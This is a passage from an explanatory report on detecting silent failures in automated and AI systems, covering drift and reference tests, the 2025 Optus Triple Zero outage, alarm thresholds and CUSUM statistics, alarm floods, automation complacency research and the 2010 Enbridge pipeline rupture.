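To estimate how common silent failures are, Bajaj collected 50 incidents. Thirty-six came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company accounts and news reports. The other 14 were composites based on anonymised company experience, which Bajaj leaves out of the main count. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours. It was two hours for infrastructure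 failures and 720 hours (30 days) for evaluation failures.

The 53% deserves little weight as an estimate for AI systems in general. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. The sample is not random, because court cases and regulatory filings favour severe incidents. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software. Bajaj labelled every incident, and M. Pandey independently labelled 20 of them. They agreed on the type of failure in all 20, but this check did not cover whether the failures were silent. All five evaluation failures were silent because Bajaj's definition of that class makes them so. The collection does establish that serious AI failures have repeatedly reached users, courts and regulators without setting off an alarm.

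### Four ways to check the answers

The water company can compare its model's current inputs with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts an input into bands and adds up (q − p) × ln(q / p), where p is a band's share of the training data and q is its share now. Suppose cool, mild and hot days made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data, and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24, just under the 0.25 that many analysts treat as a large shift. The company can run this test without knowing the true outcomes, and it would reveal a temperature reading stuck at 18°C within a week or two. It would not detect the bottling plant, because the plant does not affect the weather. It also gives false alarms, for example every July if the company compares that month with a whole year of training data.

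Fixed questions with known answers can show whether the system itself has changed. The company saves the inputs for 200 past days, along with the forecasts the model made from them when it was new, and reruns the model on those inputs every night. If a forecast changes, the model, its settings or the hardware has changed. The test can't detect drift, because the questions stay the same while real conditions change. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the company has to compare average scores, which are subject to the same noise that made Anthropic's evaluations ineffective. If the questions leak into a model's training data, its score can rise without the model getting any better.

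Chip owners use fixed tests too. Meta runs one set on each machine every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. It also runs a quicker set alongside normal work, which covers all its machines within days. But Zheng and colleagues found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because the tests did not include the operations and numbers that set off the errors.

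When something looks wrong, ByteDance's system divides the cluster into two copies, runs the real work on both with the same data and compares the results, which should match to the last bit. This adds about 3% to the running time and finds the faulty group of machines within hours. Exact comparison only works once engineers have removed every source of randomness, including variation in the order in which chips add numbers, which can change the last digits.

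In service, the second model can be a crude rule instead of a copy. The water company could compare its forecast with a rule that predicts the same demand as on the same day last week. A week after the bottling plant opens, the rule's prediction includes the plant's demand but the model's does not, so the two start to disagree. The disagreement does not show which is wrong, and in a sudden heatwave the rule would be wrong. The comparison also fails if both use the same broken data feed or make the same errors.

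People can check a sample of answers. If 0.8% of answers are bad and a reviewer reads 100 a day, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer that day is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. To reach 95%, the reviewer has to read about 373. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad answer on seeing it. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Bajaj includes, a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and reading them over had not shown that they were false. Reviewers' standards can also shift, as they did among voters on Chatbot Arena. Mixing some unmarked answers from earlier months into each sample would show whether the answers or the reviewers had changed.

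### When the truth arrives a month late

The most reliable check is to compare the model's decisions with what happened, but that can take a long time. A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve 100,000 card payments a day. Normally 50 of each day's approved payments are fraudulent, and the bank learns of each one 30 days later, when the customer reads a statement and disputes it. On day 1 fraudsters adopt a new method, and the number of missed frauds rises to 80 a day.

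The bank sees the results for day 1 on the morning of day 31. By then the model has approved 2,400 fraudulent payments, 900 more than usual. The usual daily count is 50 and varies by about √50 ≈ 7, so a count of 80 stands out immediately. A smaller rise takes longer to distinguish from chance. The table is calculated assuming that the bank raises an alarm when the total since day 1 exceeds the usual total by three standard deviations, and that every count equals its expected value.

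| Missed frauds a day (normally 50) | Day of alarm | Extra frauds approved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31 | 900 |
| 60 | 35 | 340 |
| 55 | 48 | 235 |

If r is the daily rise in missed frauds and n is the number of days' results the bank needs to be sure, the extra missed frauds total r × (30 + n − 1). Better statistics can reduce n but not the 30. The table also makes the bank's task look easier than it is, because a real bank would not know on which day to start counting.

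The other checks would probably not help much. The model has not changed, so it still passes the fixed questions. The fraudsters imitate ordinary payments, so the inputs look normal. A second model trained on the same past frauds may well miss the new method too. A reviewer who reads 100 approved payments a day would see a fraud about once every twelve days, and might not recognise it.

Some customers notice fraud within a day or two, so the bank could compare the number of disputes in the first three days after payment with the usual number for that period. This would give an earlier but weaker signal. The bank may never learn whether a payment the model blocked was fraudulent, because customers don't dispute payments that did not go through. If drift leads the model to block more legitimate payments, the fraud figures will not show it and may even improve.

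## What a monitor should measure and when it should raise an alarm

Whoever sets up a monitor must decide what it should count and how far the count may stray before an alarm sounds. On 18 September 2025 Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, was counting the wrong things, and for about 13 hours nobody at the company understood that most emergency calls from one part of its network were failing. The equipment was conventional, and the published accounts mention no AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any monitor that counts events, including one that counts an AI model's mistakes.

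### The Optus outage of 18 September 2025

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter the traffic between parts of a network. The first fifteen upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, although the six previous upgrades to this type of firewall had not involved isolation. Isolation is safe if someone reroutes the traffic first. Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that omitted rerouting, and three reviewers missed the omission. Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive, established these facts in an independent review for the Optus board. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) and TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* both describe the review in detail.

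When Nokia locked the gateway at Regency Park, ordinary calls dropped out briefly and then connected through other gateways. Calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, did not recover in the same way. A phone has to register again for each emergency call, and if the gateway is unavailable, the phone must decide whether to try another gateway or another company's network. Most phones failed to get through. Optus may have made this worse by cutting the time a phone spends on one attempt from 600 seconds to 10, which it did to help some Google phones that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other Australian networks allow between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus has since gone back to 600.

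Optus gave a Senate committee a timeline, which EFTM's *Optus grilled by Senators over Triple-Zero outage* (2025) printed. These are the main entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:18 a.m. | The first emergency call fails. |
| 12:20 a.m. | Nokia opens an incident ticket after a spike in its monitoring graphs. |
| 12:47 a.m. | Optus opens a ticket with Nokia. |
| 2:10 a.m. | Nokia finishes the night's work. |
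| 10:13 a.m. | A customer tells an Optus call centre about a problem with Triple Zero. Three more do so by 12:57 p.m. |
| 1:15 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service warns Optus. |
| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Optus asks for the change to be reversed. |
| 2:34 p.m. | Emergency calls work again. |

(TelSoc puts the ambulance service's warning at 1:31 p.m., which hardly changes the length of the silence.)

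According to the news agency AAP, 455 of 605 callers (75%) never got through. Another 66 connected through a competitor's network and 84 by another route within Optus. Optus has linked two deaths to the outage. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* notes that coroners were still investigating when the inquiry published its report in September 2026. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court.

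Two days after the outage, the Optus chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that ordinary calls had been connecting, that national call volumes had shown nothing unusual, and that there was no alarm to show that emergency calls were failing. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* also reports him saying that initial tests after the change found nothing wrong. But Schott's review found that the checks after the work did show the rate of failed calls rising, and that the engineers missed it.

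Both companies also failed to pursue the two early tickets because the tickets coincided with planned work. A more specific alarm might have been harder to explain away. Engineers expect odd spikes in a graph during an upgrade, but not an alert that most emergency calls through one gateway have failed in the past hour.

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the chosen, reviewed procedure exactly as written, and that the review made little attempt to find out why each decision made sense at the time. The objection is strongest for the tenth item on Schott's list, that Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, because more care on the night could not have changed that. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*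 (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that the board accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, which include better detection of incidents as well as stricter control of network changes.

### Why the national figures looked normal

Telstra, a competitor of Optus, told the Senate inquiry that it had detected nothing on the day of the outage, even though it answers every Triple Zero call in the country under a government contract and transfers callers to the police, fire or ambulance service. It said that, apart from a few brief and partly contradictory messages from Optus, it learned of the outage from a televised press conference the next day. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports Telstra's reasons for missing the outage.

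Telstra answers about 32,000 emergency calls a day, or roughly 18,700 in 14 hours. A loss of 455 is 2.4% of that. The true fall was probably nearer 2%, because about a fifth of the calls that reach the service are misdials or end before anyone answers, going by the totals in the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). The size of the loss depends heavily on which calls one counts:

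| Calls counted | Expected in 14 hours | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency calls in Australia | 18,700 | 2.4% |
| All emergency calls from Optus customers, if they make a quarter of the total (an assumption) | 4,700 | 10% |
| Emergency calls that depended on the locked gateway | 605 | 75% |

Telstra said that the variation was within the normal range, which is plausible but less obvious than the small percentage makes it look. If calls arrived independently at a steady average rate, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For 18,700 calls that is about 137, so a shortfall of 455 would be more than three standard deviations and detectable by the end of the outage. In practice, weather, holidays and big events also change the total. If one Thursday typically differs from another by 5%, that is more than 900 calls, about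 twice the shortfall. Telstra also could not have noticed the 66 extra calls that reached it through other companies' networks, because they were spread over three jurisdictions and 14 hours.

A national total of emergency calls can reveal a national failure. When the whole Optus network went down in November 2023, Telstra suspected a problem with emergency calls, possibly by comparing volumes with the previous day's, according to iTnews' *Comms dept staffers with Optus unable to call Triple Zero during outage*. Telstra had no duty to find the 2025 fault, since each company is responsible for detecting faults in its own network. Optus needed a narrower count than the national total to detect it.

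Overall scores can hide failures in AI systems too. When Anthropic misrouted some requests in August 2025, a separate quality score for each group of servers would have been more likely than an overall score to expose the problem.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Optus had monitored only one region in the affected area, where 10 emergency calls normally connect each hour, with an alarm after any hour in which two or fewer did. If the counts are Poisson with mean λ, the chance of exactly x calls in an hour is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!. With λ = 10, the chance of an alarm in any given hour is e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50), or about 0.3%. If 75% of calls fail, λ drops to 2.5, and that chance rises to about 54%.

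An alarm that sounds while the service is working is a false alarm. A miss is a failure that the monitor does not flag, here within a given hour, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the failure to the alarm. Raising the threshold makes misses rarer and false alarms more common:

| Alarm at or below | False alarms, on average | Chance of catching a 75% loss each hour | Average detection delay |
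|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | one in 83 days | 29% | 3.5 hours |
| 2 calls | one in 15 days | 54% | 1.8 hours |
| 3 calls | one in 4 days | 76% | 1.3 hours |
| 4 calls | one in 34 hours | 89% | 1.1 hours |

Any of these would have been much better than 13 hours. With the alarm set at two calls, the chance that it would not have sounded within four hours is about 4%.

The example makes detection look easier than it is at night, when people make fewer emergency calls. If the normal rate at 4 a.m. is three an hour, the same alarm would go off in 42% of such hours with nothing wrong, and one such hour in twenty would have no calls at all by chance. So the threshold has to vary with the time of day. In the quietest hours, such as when the Optus outage began, the monitor has to add up calls over several hours to distinguish a fault from chance.

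A wider count than the regional one would have worked better if it had covered everyone who depended on that gateway. The 605 callers over 14 hours come to about 43 an hour. On the same assumptions, an alarm set at 20 or fewer connected calls in an hour for that whole group would give a false alarm about once in a year and a half, and would catch a 75% loss within the first hour more than 99% of the time. The narrowest count is not always the best, because a count that covers less than the area of the failure leaves out evidence. Optus could not have known in advance which equipment would fail, but it did know which calls depended on each gateway.

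### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm rule that gives few false alarms can still be wrong most of the time it sounds. This depends on the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs at all. Call the base rate b, the chance of an alarm during a failure d, and the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong f. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose the invented region loses 75% of its emergency calls in one hour out of every 10,000, or a little under an hour a year. If the monitor detects such an hour with probability d = 0.54 and raises a false alarm in a normal hour with probability f = 0.0028, then over 10,000 hours it will raise about 28 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of raising a true one. Only about 2% of its alarms will be genuine. Someone who has answered 28 false alarms will probably be slower to answer the next alarm.

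A better threshold cannot fix this, because failures are rare and, over thousands of hours, some hours will be quiet by chance. The operator needs a second, independent piece of evidence. A simple way to get it is an end-to-end test, which tries out the whole service, in this case by placing a test emergency call.

Suppose each alarm automatically triggers five test calls from the region and reaches a person only if at least two fail. If 1% of test calls fail for trivial reasons when the service is working, two or more will fail about once in a thousand alarms. If the service is losing 75% of calls, at least two of the five will fail 98% of the time. About 95% of the alarms that reach a person would then be genuine, instead of 2%, for a delay of a few minutes. (This assumes that the test calls fail independently of one another. A broken test phone would fail all five.)

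### Adding up small losses

An alarm that judges each hour separately is slow to detect a modest, persistent loss. If the region loses 30% of its calls, an average of seven still connect each hour. The alarm goes off only when two or fewer connect in an hour. The chance of that is 3%, so the alarm takes 34 hours on average to detect the loss. About 72 calls go missing over a day, which is strong evidence of a problem, but the alarm doesn't combine evidence across hours.

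A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfall. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for factory inspection. If x is the number of calls that connect in hour t, the total S is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + k − x(t)),

and the alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h. The reference value k lies between the normal rate and the rate during the failure one wants to catch. With a normal rate of 10 and a failing rate of 7, k can be 8. In a normal hour S tends to fall by 2, and in a failing hour it tends to rise by 1. The maximum with zero stops a run of busy hours from building up credit that would mask a later loss.

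With k = 8 and h = 10, suppose the hourly counts are 11, 7, 6, 8, 5, 7, 6 and 7. S takes the values 0, 1, 3, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so the alarm sounds in the eighth hour. The lowest hourly count is 5, well above the two-call threshold.

This test detects a steady 30% loss in about nine hours on average, compared with 34 for the two-call rule, and raises false alarms about as often, roughly once every two to three weeks. It is slightly slower to detect a sudden 75% loss, taking a little over two hours instead of 1.8, so an operator might well run both.

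CUSUM effectively restarts each time S returns to zero, so nobody has to know when the trouble began, whereas the hypothetical bank had to know this about its missed frauds. For the bank, a rise is the bad sign, so the formula becomes max(0, S + x − k).

CUSUM would not have made Telstra's national count a reliable way to detect the outage. It works best when random variation in one hour is independent of the next, because the ups and downs then cancel while a real loss accumulates. But call volume can stay low all day on a quiet Thursday, and S would climb just as it does during an outage. The usual remedy is to subtract a forecast for each hour before summing, but the test can then be no better than the forecast.

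### Thousands of monitors at once

A large company might run 2,000 monitors like the regional one, split by area, equipment or type of phone. Each gives one false alarm every 15 days, so together they give about 133 a day, or 5.5 an hour.

Making every monitor stricter fails at this scale. To keep the total to one false alarm a day, each of the 2,000 monitors may go off by chance only once in 48,000 hours. But in a region that averages 10 calls an hour, an hour with no calls happens by chance more often than that, so even monitors set to sound only at zero would produce about two false alarms a day. They would also have only an 8% chance each hour of catching a 75% loss, so detection would take just over 12 hours on average, about as long as Optus took with no regional monitors.

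The automatic test calls help more. They would cut false alarms from 133 a day to about one a week, but would require 665 test calls a day. Before calling anyone, a program can also check whether the alarms have something in common, such as a shared gateway. If five regions went quiet in the same hour by chance, they would be very unlikely to all be behind one gateway.

These totals assume that the monitors go off independently. On an unusually quiet public holiday, hundreds might go off at once even though every telephone in the country works. Comparing each region with the rest of the country on the same day, as well as with its own past, prevents many of these false alarms. It would also hide a failure that hit every region equally, so the company still needs the national count.

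### The outcome users need, at the scale where failures occur

The Optus case suggests that monitors should measure the outcome users need, at the scale where failures occur. Following either part of this advice would have made a difference. Ordinary calls were a poor substitute for emergency calls because they recovered by a different route, and the national total of emergency calls was far too broad.

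A monitor's definition of a successful emergency call needs a time limit based on how long a frightened caller will wait. Schott found that a phone could need 40 to 60 seconds to connect through another company's network, and doubted that people in an emergency would stay on a silent line that long. A monitor that counts any eventual connection as a success would pass a service even if many callers hung up before they connected.

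A call completion rate is the number of calls that connect divided by the number attempted. It needs no forecast of demand, but it is accurate only if it includes the attempts that failed early. Shortly after service returned, Optus (2025) emailed the communications department that 10 calls might have been affected. The actual number of failures was about 45 times that. TelSoc reports that the records were hard to find because the calls had never reached the core emergency systems. Extracting them originally took about 12 hours, and Optus says it has cut this to about 90 minutes.

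A monitor should usually group users by whatever they have in common, which need not be a place. Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure* reports that Optus introduced state-by-state monitoring within days of the September outage. Such monitoring would probably have caught that outage, but would be unlikely to have caught a later one at Dapto in New South Wales. Critical Comms' *Optus updates* counted 12 failed emergency calls in the Dapto outage, at least three of them tests.

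On 24 September 2025, a Samsung phone on a different company's network could not reach Triple Zero because the phone's software was outdated. The network was working, so a map would not have helped. The Department of Infrastructure says its questions about this call led investigators to a wider defect in older Samsung models. About 49,000 of these phones could not be repaired with an update. To find that pattern, a monitor would have had to sort calls by phone model and software version, and collecting enough calls from a rare model might have taken months.

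### What better monitoring costs

TelSoc reports that Optus now makes about 2,000 test calls a day to Triple Zero, organised by statistical areas that mostly have between 30,000 and 130,000 residents. If Optus spread the calls evenly across Australia's roughly 350 areas, each would get one about every four hours, so a fault in a single area could go undetected for hours. A fault at a gateway would show up much sooner. If a tenth of the test calls crossed the broken gateway, about eight would do so each hour, and six of them would fail at the failure rate of September 2025. Test calls can also detect faults at 4 a.m., when there are too few real calls to rely on.

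If a person had to answer each test call, 2,000 of them would add about 6% to Telstra's daily load, and more if other companies did the same. Schott's suggestion that customers test their own phones is also in tension with Australian rules, which already tell phone companies to keep non-genuine emergency calls to a minimum. Test phones may also behave differently from customers' phones. In laboratory tests, Apple and Samsung handsets tried different ways to get around a missing gateway, so a company that tests with one brand could miss a failure that affects the other.

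In its *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026), Optus supports standards based on outcomes, such as a minimum completion rate, but warns against making a network answerable for the whole path from the phone to the emergency service. It points out that it cannot guarantee a connection from an untested phone bought abroad. That is a reasonable argument about who should be liable for a failure, but a weak one against measuring the whole path, because a company can look for failures in parts it does not control without accepting the blame for them.

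Optus could have used reports to its call centre to detect the outage sooner. Five customers rang to report, correctly, that Triple Zero was not working. Staff followed a script that asked about immediate danger, and they escalated none of the reports. A single report could be a mistake or a fault in one phone. But if such false alarms arrived once a week on average, the chance of another within 34 minutes, the gap between the first two calls that morning, would be about 0.3%. If the second report had prompted a test call, and the repair had then taken the same 43 minutes as it did after Optus declared a major incident, emergency calls would have been working again by about 11:30 a.m., three hours earlier than they were. At the average rate of loss, roughly 100 fewer callers would have failed to get through. Optus now requires call centre staff to escalate reports of failed Triple Zero calls.

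Another Optus outage, in September 2026, lasted 76 minutes and blocked 46 emergency calls. The company said its monitoring had identified the problem within minutes, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). This is little evidence that the new monitoring would catch a repeat of the 2025 outage, because about 190,000 customers also could not make ordinary calls, which Optus was already monitoring.

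## Why people in charge miss or misread alarms

Optus staff did not act on two incident tickets and five correct customer reports, so a warning can reach people without prompting action. This can happen because they have stopped monitoring automation that is usually right, because too many alarms arrive at once, or because they notice an alarm and attribute it to a harmless cause. These causes need different remedies; removing surplus alarms, for instance, does little for an operator who saw the right alarm and misjudged it. Most of the evidence comes from conventional control systems and laboratory experiments, and little from AI in control rooms.

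### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can leave its operator with an impossible job. Her argument was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
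2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. It is usually necessary when something is already wrong, so an out-of-practice operator faces a harder task than usual.
3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Someone who has only been watching has much less to go on.
4. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching.
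5. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm system fails, as it did before the North American blackout of 2003. After a long period of good service, the operator will not be watching it closely.
6. The company installed the automation because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator cannot check each decision in real time, only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

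Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks at the invented water company, the control software runs the pumps harder, and the tank level stays normal until the pumps reach their limit. An operator who watches only the level won't notice the leak until then.

The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its claim about checking decisions probably applies even more to a trained model, because there are no written rules to compare the model's decisions with afterwards.

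### Experiments on supervising automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch malfunctions that an automatic monitor misses. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition, they steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation watched for system malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at catching the automation's misses than those in the alternating group.

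Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described in more detail what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the automation caught 14 (87.5%) when its reliability was high and 9 (56.25%) when it was low. After the fourth block, the group with varying reliability was detecting over 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

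Within the constant group, results did not differ significantly between automation that missed two malfunctions per block and automation that missed seven. More frequent failures apparently did not keep people alert, and variation in reliability seems to have mattered more. The subgroups were small, however, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected them very efficiently at every level of automation reliability. This suggests that the problem came from dividing attention between tasks. The automation missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a control-room operator may wait years for a serious one, so these results do not test Bainbridge's claim about rare events.

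Experience may not do much to prevent complacency about automation. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to flag.

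A more recent experiment looked at gradual decline. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed data from 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They checked its individual verdicts and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable than in training. The aid started at 75% or 90% accuracy and then either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any announcement. The fitted model gives these chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the hundredth trial:

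| Actual drop in accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Participants had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of 4.6 points with the better aid and 2.5 points with the worse one, a difference of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). Detection was also slow, and a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of reporting even a 10-point drop within 20 trials.

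People with the more accurate aid were less willing to report that it had declined, which also helped them avoid many false reports. Some of their caution was justified. An aid with 90% accuracy makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, and that number varies by about 3 by chance, so five extra errors are weak evidence of a decline. But five extra errors from a 75% aid are even weaker evidence, because its error count varies by about 4, and participants were still more likely to report a decline in that aid.

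Both sets of experiments found that people can miss failures in automation they have been told to supervise. Their results differ on the effect of reliability, since Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between their two constant reliability levels, possibly because the tasks were different. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants had to catch individual malfunctions while doing two other jobs, whereas Tan and colleagues' participants had one inspection job and had to notice a trend. People may therefore miss a slow decline even when they have only one job.

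*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) is closer to critical infrastructure. In one of its experiments, 33 participants evaluated an AI that made no errors, missed people, or both missed people and gave false alarms. But judging an AI's errors is different from noticing one during a long shift, which few experiments seem to have tested.

### Too many alarms at once

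On 20 September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. More than 3,700 alarms had sounded in the previous 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. Four operators sharing them equally would each have had about 47 seconds per alarm. The CSB found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical ones late or incorrectly.

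The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for alarms in the process industries. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a message that needs no response should not be one. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers*, an article hosted by a maker of control systems, lists typical limits for one operator:

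| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Alarms per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |

The alarm targets largely come from ISA-18.2 and two similar publications, EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682, but plants often set their own action levels, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering. An alarm flood begins when more than 10 new alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in a 10-minute period.

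Daily averages can hide a flood of alarms. Suppose an operator receives 250 alarms in ten minutes and 30 over the rest of the day. This total meets the daily target, and a flood that lasts only those ten minutes takes up 0.7% of the day. Only the limit on the worst ten minutes reveals the problem. After the refinery fire, the CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate. ISA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

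The limits also do not measure whether alarms are worth answering. The imaginary telephone company with 2,000 monitors had 133 false alarms a day. One operator could receive them all and stay well within the daily target, even though almost none of the alarms that operator received would be genuine.

### The Enbridge pipeline rupture

Line 6B, an oil pipeline owned by Enbridge, burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010. Enbridge ran the pipeline from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, with conventional software. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the accident as *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

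The pipe burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appeared almost at once. By 6:03 p.m. the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, had raised its alarm for the largest leaks. The analyst responsible for that software attributed the alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble in a pipe that is not completely full of oil. Staff often saw column separation when they started or stopped a pipeline, and its readings resemble those of a rupture. The alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. The next shift's leader later said that nobody had mentioned the alarm at the handover.

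The new shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and leak alarms began eight minutes later. Pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station stayed near zero. Company rules required staff to stop pumping if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes, but they followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and they pumped for about an hour. By then 396,000 gallons an hour were entering the line, and the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that the line either had drained during the shutdown or was leaking.

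At 6:35 a.m. the shift leader consulted a supervisor. The analyst on duty called the leak alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular because the analyst dismissed evidence of a leak by assuming the rival explanation was true. The supervisor approved another attempt, and staff pumped for half an hour more.

An operator on the third shift checked the earlier records and noticed that pressure had fallen sharply during the shutdown. At 10:16 a.m. a shift leader asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and was content to let staff restart the line.

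Residents had been calling 911 about a smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched with gas detectors and found nothing, and dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and staff closed valves on either side of the rupture within minutes. The pipeline had released about 843,000 gallons, 81% of it during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

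The staff had noticed the alarms and discussed them for hours, so neither fading attention nor an alarm flood is the main explanation. The NTSB found that few of them had experienced a rupture and that supervisors deferred to the analyst. Nobody first checked the terrain or the alarm history. The land around Marshall was too flat to make column separation likely, and leak alarms on this line were rare. The staff also took the lack of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak, without asking anyone in Marshall.

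Staff at the same control centre had made this mistake in 1991, when they attributed alarms to column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour, according to an NTSB passage that The Tyee (2012) reprinted. The ten-minute rule dates from that accident.

Some invented numbers show why the first explanation was reasonable and the later ones were not. Suppose 99 out of 100 such alarms are due to column separation and one is due to a rupture, and that pumping restores the pressure in 95% of column separations but never after a rupture. If the pressure fails to return, the chance of a rupture rises from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, which is already far too high to keep pumping. A second failure would raise it to about 80% if the two attempts were independent, though they would not be fully independent, because an unusually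 persistent bubble could make both fail. At Enbridge, the failed restart did not change the diagnosis.

### How well the remedies work

Fewer false alarms should make the remaining ones more credible. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites research in which people working with an automated aid did better than people alone only when the aid's false alarm rate was relatively low. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the Toledo refinery now reviews its alarm floods daily and monthly, but this does not show whether its operators respond better. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that choosing the right alarms matters more than reaching a particular number of them. The Enbridge case supports this, because leak alarms on Line 6B were already rare and staff still dismissed them.

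Planting test faults would give operators something to find, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues also give the idea only limited support. A constant supply of extra failures made no significant difference. Varying the reliability every ten minutes did help, but a utility can hardly do that with its real protection. Simulator exercises avoid weakening the real protection, although staff know they are being tested. Planting faults during live work also risks somebody dismissing a real alarm as a test.

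Rotating tasks has somewhat better support. People in the 1993 experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests changing the person at the screen often. She also proposed letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched one task between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks for 18 people, and found no lasting drop in performance when they returned to manual work. The experiment did not test whether this would prepare anyone for a rare emergency. At Enbridge, an operator who came on at a shift change questioned the diagnosis, but information about the first leak alarm had been lost at an earlier shift change.

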